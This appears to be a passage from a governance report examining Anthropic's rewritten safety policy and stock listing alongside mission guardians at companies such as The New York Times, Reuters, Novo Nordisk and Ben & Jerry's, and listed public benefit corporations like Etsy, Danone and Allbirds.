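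Anthropic may also have been willing to declare the threshold because doing so had become less burdensome. Under the July policy, meeting it commits the company to ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of its models' alignment and externally reviewed risk reports, but does not require a pause. IT之家 also describes sceptics who suspected that a warning about self-improving AI might work as advertising to investors.

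### A policy rewritten before the listing

On 24 February 2026, nine months before its shares began trading, Anthropic dropped its public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It had made that commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

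Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, gave the same reason to Time magazine. Firstpost quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also complained that policymakers now put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

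The new policy divides safeguards into those Anthropic will adopt whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model moved into the second group. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if every serious competitor has shown that its safeguards are strong. Neither condition applies when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless.

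Anthropic's old safety policy was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They also explain that the policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They were unhappy about the new policy at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not follow.

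That incentive had become stronger by early 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the policy's next threshold for automated research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Reaching the threshold would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risks. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation.

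Anthropic was still private, so neither a share price nor public shareholders could have caused the change directly. It did have private investors, and had raised $30 billion earlier that month. The Financial Times had reported in December 2025 that it had hired lawyers to prepare for a possible listing, and Fortune (2026) later mentioned the dropped pledge alongside the company's race with OpenAI to go public. An unconditional promise to pause could also have led to lawsuits if it appeared in a prospectus and the company did not expect to keep it. The prospect of a listing may have encouraged the rewrite, but competition and a threshold that was getting close are enough to explain it.

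In April, before listing, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund had wanted more independent checking, and this was a modest step towards it.

The listing has not changed the procedure for amending the February policy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. According to IT之家, Anthropic told investors in early November that it was considering another revision, to ensure that humans stay in charge of developing its most advanced models. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still showed July's version as current, so the next revision will be the first it makes as a listed company.

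## Listed companies controlled by trusts and foundations

By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for barely two weeks, so its trust had yet to face angry public shareholders. Other trusts and foundations have spent decades protecting a mission inside a listed company. Each of the four below has had a serious fight over control.

| Company | Exchange | Guardian | Source of its power |
|---|---|---|---|
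| The New York Times Company | NYSE | A trust run by the Ochs-Sulzberger family | Unlisted Class B shares, which elect about 70% of the board |
| Reuters, now part of Thomson Reuters | London and Nasdaq from 1984; now Toronto and Nasdaq | Reuters Founders Share Company | One founders share that could outvote all others in a takeover |
| Novo Nordisk | Copenhagen and NYSE | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Over 70% of the votes, with just over 25% of the shares |
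| Ben & Jerry's | Not listed itself since 2000; its parents trade in London, Amsterdam and New York | Independent directors who choose their own successors | The agreements and articles from its sale to Unilever |

### The New York Times and its unhappy investors

Adolph Ochs bought The New York Times in 1896, and his descendants control it through a trust that exists to keep the paper independent and "unselfishly devoted to the public welfare". The trust's control comes from Class B shares, which make up less than 1% of the company. Public shareholders hold Class A shares, which elect about 30% of the directors and vote on a few other matters.

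Hassan Elmasry managed a Morgan Stanley fund that owned about 7% of the Class A shares. From 2006 he campaigned against the two share classes, which he thought protected managers from the consequences of poor results. At the 2007 annual meeting, holders of 42% of the Class A votes withheld support from the directors they could elect, but they could not vote on the directors the family elected. The family kept both share classes, and Morgan Stanley sold its stake that autumn.

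Two investment firms, Harbinger and Firebrand, then built up nearly a fifth of the Class A shares and nominated four directors for 2008. Class A shareholders elected only four of the thirteen directors, so the firms' nominees would have been a minority even if all four had won. The company settled by enlarging the board to fifteen and giving the firms two seats. The firms wanted the company to sell side businesses and invest more in digital publishing, and it did much of that over the next five years with the family still in control.

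Keeping control of the New York Times Company was expensive for the Ochs-Sulzberger family. In early 2009 the share price fell below $5, the company suspended its dividend, and it borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at about 14% interest. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, had similar legal protection and enough votes to refuse any bid, but in 2007 it sold to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation for about $5 billion. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so a high price would not tempt them in the same way, though they also lack the attachment to the company that a family develops over a century.

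### Reuters waives its own rule

When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, its articles of association barred any shareholder from holding 15% or more of the votes. The trustees of the Founders Share Company could also use their single share to outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take control. Their job was to protect the Reuters Trust Principles, which require unbiased news and forbid control of the agency by "any one interest, group or faction".

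In 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times Reuters' limit for any one shareholder. The trustees could have blocked the deal, but they waived the limit for Woodbridge for as long as the family controls it. In return, the Trust Principles were extended to all of Thomson Reuters, and Woodbridge promised to support them. Pehr Gyllenhammar, who chaired the trustees, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters were too weak to survive on its own. The deal closed in April 2008.

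The trustees set aside their clearest rule, which forbids control by one interest, because they thought a weak company could not serve the mission. They may have been right. Reuters gained a richer owner, and when Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business in 2018, the buyers agreed to pay Reuters News at least $325 million a year for 30 years. But the rule is still in the company's principles, and Woodbridge now owns about 70% of the company. AI developers make much the same argument as the trustees when they relax a safety rule to keep up with competitors.

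### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had fallen behind its American competitor Eli Lilly by 2025. Its shares had lost 56% in a year (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*), and it had already replaced its chief executive. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and its controlling foundation could not agree on what to do next. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills, while the foundation wanted a much bigger change.

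Novo Nordisk's chair, Helge Lund, its vice chair and five independent directors decided not to stand again. Lund acknowledged that the foundation's majority of the votes had influenced the decision to call a shareholder meeting. The company reported that the meeting, held on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company too. Other investors own nearly three-quarters of the shares but have less than 30% of the votes, so they could not have kept the old board in office.

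The dispute that led to the change was about the company's performance, not medical research or patients' access to drugs. Sørensen told analysts that the two sides had disagreed over "speed and scope" and that the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) wanted him to help the new management regain growth and to find a permanent chair within two or three years.

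The foundation would probably not accept that performance and mission are separate. Its first objective is to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's commercial and research activities, and the company's payments help fund the foundation's grants, so rescuing the business is part of its mission. A guardian whose mission is safety may have to hold the business back, and the Novo case is little evidence of whether a foundation would do that.

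### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for progressive politics, agreed in 2000 to sell itself to the consumer goods company Unilever on unusual terms. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations, while an eleven-seat board took responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Nine of the directors were independent. They elected their own successors, and Unilever had no right to dismiss them.

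The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The board later claimed that its objections had stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022, because the board did not want Ben & Jerry's ice cream sold in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Israeli law prevented the licensee from serving only part of its territory. The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, went against the board's wishes by adding a promise to stay in Israel by other means.

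Several American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever shares, and Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee sued. In June 2022, before his contract expired, Unilever settled by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever and settled that December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights groups, and in 2023 it added at least ten years of payments to support Palestinian almond farmers. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking its statements about Gaza.

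Ben & Jerry's owners eventually forced out its independent directors. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Around the same time, new bylaws limited the independent directors to nine years, including years already served. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that Unilever had stopped funding, joined the lawsuit against Magnum, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

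On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. According to Stempel, in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, the judge found that the merger agreement gave neither the directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue some missed payments.

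Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also signalled that it would replace its foundation. Ben Cohen, one of its founders, said the company had added the directors improperly, while a company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). Magnum has accused Mittal of being abusive and fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*), and she is suing both companies for defamation.

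The guardians' seats depended partly on bylaws, which the owner changed. When the guardians went to court, they could not enforce much of the agreement that protected them. Anthropic's trust is safer from this kind of bylaw change because its right to elect directors is in the charter.

### The argument that guardians do too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because founders, staff and investors will wear them down. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue, with Ben & Jerry's as their main example, that guardians can also do too much.

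A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but it cannot tie a guardian's pay to benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough. If guardians also choose their own successors, investors cannot dismiss them for bad judgment. Guardians may therefore both harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, and the licensee ended up with permanent rights there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned and most of them left, as did several safety-minded researchers later.

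Their remedy is an override that lets investors remove the guardians, like the one Anthropic had as a private company. Fried told Gioino that he expected guardians to back off if investors strongly opposed them, so the override could work without anyone using it. He and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians without an override. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to start their own AI companies, did not adopt guardians.

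The listing has made Anthropic a worse example of this remedy. Its founders and employees now probably hold the override, so public shareholders get little of the protection that Fried and Reiter had in mind.

### What three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine outside investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. Two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, gave investors no way to override the guardians, and both had a crisis. Two cases are weak evidence that such arrangements usually lead to a crisis, because even if only half of them did, two chosen at random both would a quarter of the time.

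Anthropic's quiet record is even weaker evidence that an override works. Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted about 21 years before their crisis and OpenAI's lasted nearly five, which makes two crises in roughly 26 years, or 0.08 a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through three years without a crisis is

e^(−0.08 × 3) ≈ 0.79

Anthropic's trust was not quite three years old when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026. It would probably have avoided a crisis in that time whether or not investors could override it. The calculation behind this estimate treats very different companies as alike, so it is only a rough guide to how little can be learned from three years.

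The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter mention a loss of almost $10 billion in market value around the announcement, and Gioino reports a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and a news story that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its shares attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Another story they cite linked its chief executive's later departure to the company's "GSK debacle", a failed bid for the drugmaker's consumer health business. The dispute clearly cost Unilever money and distracted the company, but it probably did much less harm than those totals suggest. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

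Whether the guardians defeated their own mission depends on what that mission was. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that a boycott fell outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. If they are right, the board failed at something outside its job. It had two fairly quiet decades doing the job it was given, and may have saved a factory.

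OpenAI is an awkward example for a different reason, because the independent review did not attribute Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal to safety concerns. OpenAI may have become less safe when researchers left, but nobody knows how many would have left without the dismissal.

### The companies set apart

Fried and Reiter think a severe conflict with investors is impossible at Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, whose guardians need profits to fund grants or a school, so they exclude both companies. The distinction is sensible and explains why Novo's foundation acted like an impatient owner, but Hershey's history shows that it does not always hold.

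A charitable trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children controls Hershey. In 2002 its trustees planned to sell the company, and the share price jumped. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. Investors took this loss because a public official put other interests first, even though the trust had a financial mission.

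Reuters could have been a fourth case. Its trustees had no need to maximise profit and could outvote investors to protect the news. Their power was narrower than that of OpenAI's directors because it mainly concerned ownership, but it still conflicted with investors' interests, since blocking a takeover could cost shareholders a large premium. The trustees served for 24 years in a listed company without a public crisis, then accepted a takeover. Adding Reuters to the sample makes guardians look less dangerous to investors and more likely to do too little. The New York Times fits less well because the controlling family's own money is at stake.

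### Research on foundation ownership

Denmark offers a much larger sample, since foundations control many of its biggest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and Caspar Rose, compared foundation-controlled companies on the Copenhagen exchange with other companies listed there. The foundation-controlled companies did at least as well on accounting returns and market value, and their risk-adjusted share returns appeared to be higher. This surprised economists, who would expect a company to perform worse when its controller has no personal stake in its profits.

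*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to plan beyond the next quarter. However, foundation-owned companies also tend to fund growth from their own profits, which AI developers cannot easily do when their computing commitments run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

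Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), followed 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation's leaders were from the company's management, for example whether different people sat on the two boards. Companies with more separation tended to perform better financially. They suggest that distant foundation boards judge the company as an outside owner would, without becoming attached to its managers.

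Anthropic does fairly well at separating its trust from its board, since the trustees appoint directors but do not sit on the board themselves. OpenAI does badly, because most of its foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Novo Nordisk's separation from its foundation weakened in 2025, when Sørensen began chairing both.

These studies have limits. Founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful, so foundation ownership may not fully explain the companies' later results. Danish foundations also answer to a public supervisor, which Anthropic's trust does not. Most importantly, the studies measured profit, debt and survival, which do not show whether a foundation that keeps a drug company profitable would keep a dangerous product off the market. A foundation's greater distance from management could make the danger harder for it to see.

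### An override when the guardian matters most

Fried and Reiter concede that letting investors override guardians makes guardians more likely to do too little. But they argue that investors would not use the override when humanity was really in danger, and might fear public anger or government intervention if they did. That is probably true when the danger is obvious, but guardians are most useful when it is uncertain and delay is expensive.

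Suppose releasing a model now carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $1 trillion and the company $100 billion. The expected loss is $50 billion for outsiders and $5 billion for the company. A delay that removed the risk but cost the company $20 billion in sales would be worth it for society as a whole, because it would avoid $55 billion in expected losses. Investors who counted only their own money would want to override the guardian, because the company would be giving up $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. Many of them would also think the real risk was well below 5%.

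If the guardian expected to lose an override vote, it might never order the delay, and nobody outside the company would learn that it had wanted to. Fried sees this restraint as the point of the arrangement because it stops guardians from going too far. However, it also stops them from ordering delays that are justified.

A slower override would reduce the problem. Investors could vote to remove the guardian, but the vote would take effect only after, say, six months, and any safety pause would stay in force until then. A guardian could then insist on a few months of testing, but investors would still be protected from a board like Ben & Jerry's that wanted to fight for a decade. The delay would help less if guardians cared a lot about keeping their positions, because the threat of removal would still influence them.

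### Judging technical risk in time

Novo Nordisk's foundation acted quickly partly because everyone could see that the share price had collapsed and a competitor was taking the market. Sørensen had also run the company for sixteen years and had joined the board as an observer a few months before the foundation acted. An AI safety guardian gets no such signal, because a dangerous model may raise the share price until it causes an accident. The guardian has to learn about the danger from test results or staff.

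OpenAI has, perhaps unintentionally, copied part of this arrangement by letting Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano observe its company board's meetings. Anthropic's trustees have less technical background and rely more on other people's judgment.

Reuters' trustees had an easier task in one respect. The 15% limit applied automatically, and a bidder who wanted an exception had to ask them for it, so they did not have to spot the problem themselves. At Anthropic, a model is released unless someone inside the company objects and the directors act on the objection. A charter could reverse this by requiring the trust's consent to release any model that crosses a stated danger threshold. Part-time trustees would then need expert help to answer within days, and they might still consent because, like Reuters' trustees, they believed the mission depends on a strong company.

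Ben & Jerry's board announced its decision almost eighteen months before the licence was due to expire, which gave Unilever plenty of time to undo it. A decision to hold back a model, by contrast, takes effect at once. A guardian who needs a month to decide may be too late, because a company can withdraw a released model but cannot undo the harm the model has already caused, or recover copies if it has published the model for anyone to download.

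A narrower job would help guardians decide faster and defend their decisions. Ben & Jerry's board had a broad social mission and fought over a question on which its customers, its owner and several governments disagreed. "The long-term benefit of humanity" is an even broader mission. If guardians only had to check that a company had completed its safety tests and fixed the serious problems those tests found, staff and investors would have less reason to suspect a personal agenda, and courts could more easily tell whether guardians had exceeded their powers.

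A trust or foundation needs skilled people even if its job is narrow. Novo Nordisk's foundation is one of the richest charities in the world and has its own investment company to oversee its holdings. Anthropic's trust has no such wealth, and Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives it only modest funding to cover its expenses. If the trust wanted its own experts to check a model before release, it would probably have to ask Anthropic to pay for them.

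## Listed companies with a mission and no controlling guardian

Most listed companies that profess a mission have no trust or foundation behind them. Some rely on a chief executive who believes in the mission, and others on a certificate or a legal status such as the public benefit corporation (PBC). Shareholders can take away any of these by voting or through the directors they elect. Etsy replaced its chief executive and lost its certificate in 2017, Danone removed its mission-minded chief executive in 2021, and the shoe company Allbirds gave up its PBC purpose in 2026.

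### Etsy and its certificate

Etsy runs an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. In 2012 the non-profit B Lab certified it as a B Corp, a private seal of approval for companies that score well on its assessment of their social and environmental effects. When Etsy listed on Nasdaq in April 2015, it was the second B Corp to go public, according to The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy*. Etsy was still an ordinary Delaware corporation, so the certification did not change its directors' duties.

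Etsy's shares soon lost most of their value. In early 2016 the University of Maryland (2016) attributed the fall to doubts about Etsy's business model, not its social commitments. On 2 May 2017 the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2% of the company, publicly asked Etsy to explore a sale. It also wanted to split the roles of chair and chief executive, both held by Chad Dickerson. Reuters' *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way* (2017) reported the fund's estimate that a buyer would pay $15.50 a share, 37% above the price that morning.

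Later that day Etsy reported a quarterly loss of $421,000 and announced that Dickerson would leave, according to Reuters' *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017). The board had presumably been planning the change for some time. Etsy's directors had staggered terms, but these made no difference because the directors themselves had decided to replace the chief executive.

Etsy's new chief executive, Josh Silverman, cut more than a fifth of the staff. He also closed the team that monitored the company's social and environmental work, according to *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024). B Lab required certified Delaware companies to become public benefit corporations eventually, and *B Corporations, at a crossroads* (Gunther, 2017) counted about 80 besides Etsy that had to decide that year whether to convert. Silverman gave up Etsy's certification.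 In a statement reprinted in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*, he called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies".

When Etsy listed, no listed company had yet converted to a public benefit corporation. Delaware originally required holders of 90% of the shares to approve a conversion, and lowered this to two-thirds a few months after Etsy's listing. Before its offering, Etsy could have asked a small group of founders and investors for approval, but as a listed company it needed two-thirds of all outstanding shares even under the lower threshold, including shares whose owners never vote.

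Etsy kept some of its social commitments, mostly those that did not get in the way of growth. Silverman promised to include the company's goals for its wider impact in employees' performance targets, including his own, and in 2019 Etsy began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries. But in 2018 it also raised its commission on sales from 3.5% to 5%, which took money from the artisans it was supposed to serve. By then the share price had more than tripled, and Bloomberg Businessweek had published an article titled *Investors Love Etsy’s CEO. The Artists Aren’t So Sure* (2018).

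### Danone and its chief executive

Danone, the French food company, had a stronger legal commitment than Etsy. A 2019 French law lets a company become an *entreprise à mission* (mission-driven company) by writing social and environmental goals into its articles of association, appointing a committee to monitor them and having an independent body check its progress. In June 2020 Danone became the first listed company to adopt the status. About 99% of shareholders approved, but the fund manager Artisan Partners did not, according to a New York Times report quoted by Econlib. Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chair and chief executive, said the company had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman", the economist who argued that companies should serve their shareholders (Cantale, 2021).

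Nine months later Faber had lost both jobs. The pandemic had hurt Danone's sales, especially of bottled water, while other large food companies thrived (INSEAD, *Emmanuel Faber at Danone*, 2022). Artisan and another fund, Bluebell Capital, called for his removal, although together they held less than 6% of the company, according to The Conversation. On 1 March 2021 the board decided to separate his two roles and keep him as chair. Artisan asked for a "truly independent" chair immediately, according to FIRSTonline. Two weeks later the board replaced Faber as chair with Gilles Schnepp, a director the activists favoured. Schnepp had joined the board only the previous December (Das, *Danone Confirms Ousting Of Faber As Chairman And CEO After Activist Pressure*).

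Faber's concern for the environment does not fully explain why investors turned against him. Bluebell complained that he had not found the right balance between sustainability and shareholder value, and Econlib thought the press had unfairly cast his critics as enemies of responsible business. Two insiders told ESM Magazine that directors had been arguing over his changes of strategy before the funds intervened.

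Danone kept its mission status after Faber left. Schnepp praised the company's commitment to sustainability, though FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021) doubted that this would remain a strategic priority. The structure was weak because the mission committee could monitor the company but had no vote on who ran it, whereas Anthropic's trust elects directors. Danone's articles capped the votes of any single large shareholder, but the cap did not help. The activists owned too little for it to matter, and the board removed Faber.

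### The listed public benefit corporations

Laureate Education, which runs universities, was the first PBC to list, selling $490 million of shares in 2017. The insurer Lemonade and the egg producer Vital Farms followed in 2020 (National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public*). About a dozen PBCs then listed within 18 months, according to ImpactAlpha. They included Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and Allbirds (Kiplinger's *What Are Public Benefit Corporations (PBCs)?*).

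| Company | Exchange | How it became a listed PBC | Shares with extra votes | PBC status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate | Nasdaq | Offering, 2017 | Ten-vote shares at listing | No reported vote to end it |
| Lemonade | NYSE | Offering, 2020 | None | No reported vote to end it |
| Vital Farms | Nasdaq | Offering, 2020 | None | No reported vote to end it |
| Veeva | NYSE | Listed in 2013, converted in 2021 | Ten-vote shares until 2023 | Kept |
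| Coursera | NYSE | Offering, 2021 | None | No reported vote to end it |
| Warby Parker | NYSE | Direct listing, 2021 | Ten-vote shares | No reported vote to end it |
| Allbirds | Nasdaq | Offering, 2021 | Ten-vote shares | Shareholders voted to drop its public benefit in 2026 |

Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became a public benefit corporation, a step Etsy had thought too risky. Its shareholders approved the conversion almost unanimously in January 2021, after Delaware had eased the voting requirement. Veeva's *2026 Public Benefit Corporation Report* (2026) calls this a "fundamental change" in its legal purpose and duties. But Veeva's stated benefit is to make its customers' industries more productive and create good jobs, which is close to what a successful software company would do anyway. The company has also been consistently profitable, so its directors have had little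 reason to choose between the mission and the share price.

Allbirds sold wool shoes, and its stated public benefit was environmental conservation. In March 2026, less than five years after listing at a valuation above $4 billion, it agreed to sell its brand and other assets for about $39 million (Bloomberg, *Allbirds to Wind Down After Selling Assets for Just $39 Million*, 2026). Two weeks later it announced $50 million of financing to become a supplier of computing power for AI, and asked shareholders to delete the conservation purpose from its charter (Fortune, 2026). Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* quotes the company as saying the new business "would be less focused on" conservation, and reports a 641% jump in the share price.

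Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 26,898,660 votes for the charter amendment in June and 28,038 against, or 99.9% in favour. The asset sale drew almost the same number of votes against, 28,059. Hardly anyone seems to have treated the mission as a separate question from the sale.

### Did the status change any decision?

Among these seven companies, Allbirds is the clearest example of PBC status affecting a board's actions, and the only effect was an extra item on the ballot. No Delaware court appears to have ruled that directors of a listed PBC broke their balancing duty. Directors may have privately turned down profitable plans because of the status, but companies have little reason to announce such decisions.

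Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, so customers and students who felt deceived by these companies have sued under other laws. A customer sued Allbirds over its environmental claims, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2022. Customers sued Vital Farms over how it advertised its treatment of hens. Former students of Walden University, which Laureate owned until 2021, accused the university of misleading them about the cost and length of its doctoral programmes. Walden and its new owner agreed in 2024 to pay $28.5 million.

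### What studies of PBCs have found

Research on PBCs mostly concerns companies that have not listed. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) studied 295 Delaware PBCs that received early investment between 2013 and 2019. Investors had put more than $2.5 billion into them, much of it from ordinary venture capital firms that wanted a profit. The funding rounds were slightly smaller than those of comparable companies, and investors favoured businesses that sell to consumers. The paper suggests that PBC status was probably a secondary consideration for investors, who may have liked its appeal to customers.

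*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) uses a much larger dataset of more than 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. Among start-ups founded from 2013 to 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other companies. After adjusting for when companies were founded and for some converting later, PBCs were still 2.9 percentage points more likely to raise venture capital. Unlike Dorff and colleagues, Chen and Mezzanotti found that the investments were similar in size to those in other start-ups.

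Their explanation is that PBC status helps founders with a mission find investors who share it. Venture firms invested more in PBCs after raising funds with a stated social aim, and less where states had stopped public pension funds from considering such aims. This is encouraging for a private company, which can choose its investors. A listed company cannot choose who buys its shares, so early investors' support is weak evidence of how shareholders will react to an expensive decision after listing.

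Dammann's study, the most useful one for listed companies, identified 19 operating companies that had traded publicly as public benefit corporations (PBCs) by the end of 2023. He compared the charters of the 17 with available financial data against those of 340 ordinary companies of similar size and time on the market. Only four of the 19 required more than a simple majority vote to give up PBC status, although 13 of the other 15 used such a requirement to protect other parts of their charters. Nine had shares with unequal votes. None made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit, for example by offering to pay their legal costs.

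PBC boards also had about as much protection from shareholders as other boards. PBCs averaged 5.06 and ordinary companies 5.00 on a zero-to-six scale that counted devices such as staggered terms. In *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Solomon (2021) had similarly concluded from the law itself that the form hardly changes who controls a company beyond requiring it to name a purpose.

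Dammann is fairly optimistic, because 16 of the 19 companies had a supermajority requirement, unequal votes or a B Lab certificate. That seems too generous, since Etsy lost its certificate when its management no longer wanted to meet the conditions, and unequal votes protect a mission only while the people who hold the extra votes believe in it. Only 11 companies had a supermajority requirement or unequal votes. Dammann also found that companies were more likely to have one of these two charter protections if their law firms had handled more PBC listings. Each earlier listing was associated with an increase of about nine percentage points in that likelihood. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some founders did not get advice about what they could protect.

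These studies offer little support for the idea that investors mark down PBCs, as Axios suggested some might do with Anthropic. Dammann's PBCs had an average Tobin's q of 3.87 in the year they first traded as PBCs, against 3.17 for the ordinary companies. The difference was not statistically significant, and many of the PBCs joined the market during the 2021 boom. Most had also never told investors that they would give up a lot of money for their mission.

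### Three explanations for drift

Weak finances preceded the change at Etsy, Danone and Allbirds, while Veeva prospered and kept its status. Poor results make people more willing to listen to critics and make directors doubt the people in charge. But weak finances cannot be the whole explanation, since the Ochs-Sulzberger family kept control of The New York Times through its slump in 2009. Weak finances are also hard to separate from the mission itself, because a commitment that costs money worsens the results that critics then use against it.

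A lack of voting control explains more of what happened at Etsy and Danone. Neither had a shareholder who could protect a mission-minded chief executive from the board, and funds with small stakes could credibly claim to speak for many other shareholders. But Veeva kept its public benefit status after its ten-vote shares ended in 2023, so a prosperous company may not need a controlling shareholder. Allbirds dropped its public benefit despite having ten-vote shares, but it had already sold the business the benefit was about, and no shareholder's votes could have brought that business back.

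Control therefore seems to matter most when a company is healthy but disappointing its investors. Etsy had a working marketplace in 2017, and Danone was still one of the world's largest food companies in 2021. A determined controlling shareholder could have kept either chief executive in place for several more years. An AI company that gave up some growth for safety would probably be in the same position, with a viable business but investors who wanted it to grow faster.

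The third explanation, a legal duty that nobody enforced, has the least evidence. Etsy's directors had no special duty that anyone could have enforced. Danone's status required monitoring, which continued after Faber left. Allbirds did have a balancing duty, and the 2% stake required to sue would have cost only about $560,000 at the company's market value of about $28 million after the change. But a suit could not have stopped a majority from changing the charter, and directors who sell a failing business are easy to defend in court.

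Better enforcement would have helped only if directors had ignored the mission while it was still in the charter, and none of these cases clearly shows that they did. If Allbirds had needed a separate mission guardian's approval to drop its public benefit, the guardian could at least have bargained over the new business, for example by insisting on clean electricity for its computers.

### How far the record reaches

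All these companies are much smaller than Anthropic. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described it as set to become the most valuable PBC. At its offering, Anthropic was worth more than 300 times Allbirds' peak value. A large company's share price affects the retirement savings of millions of people, so a costly safety decision at Anthropic would attract far more attention from both politicians and investors.

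The seven companies in the table also have short histories as listed PBCs. If the five with no reported vote still have the status, the histories total about 44 years, with one exit. That is a little over 2% a year, but one exit is too few for a reliable estimate. Some PBCs also failed before anyone could learn whether their mission would last. AppHarvest, a greenhouse tomato grower, filed for bankruptcy in 2023, about two and a half years after listing.

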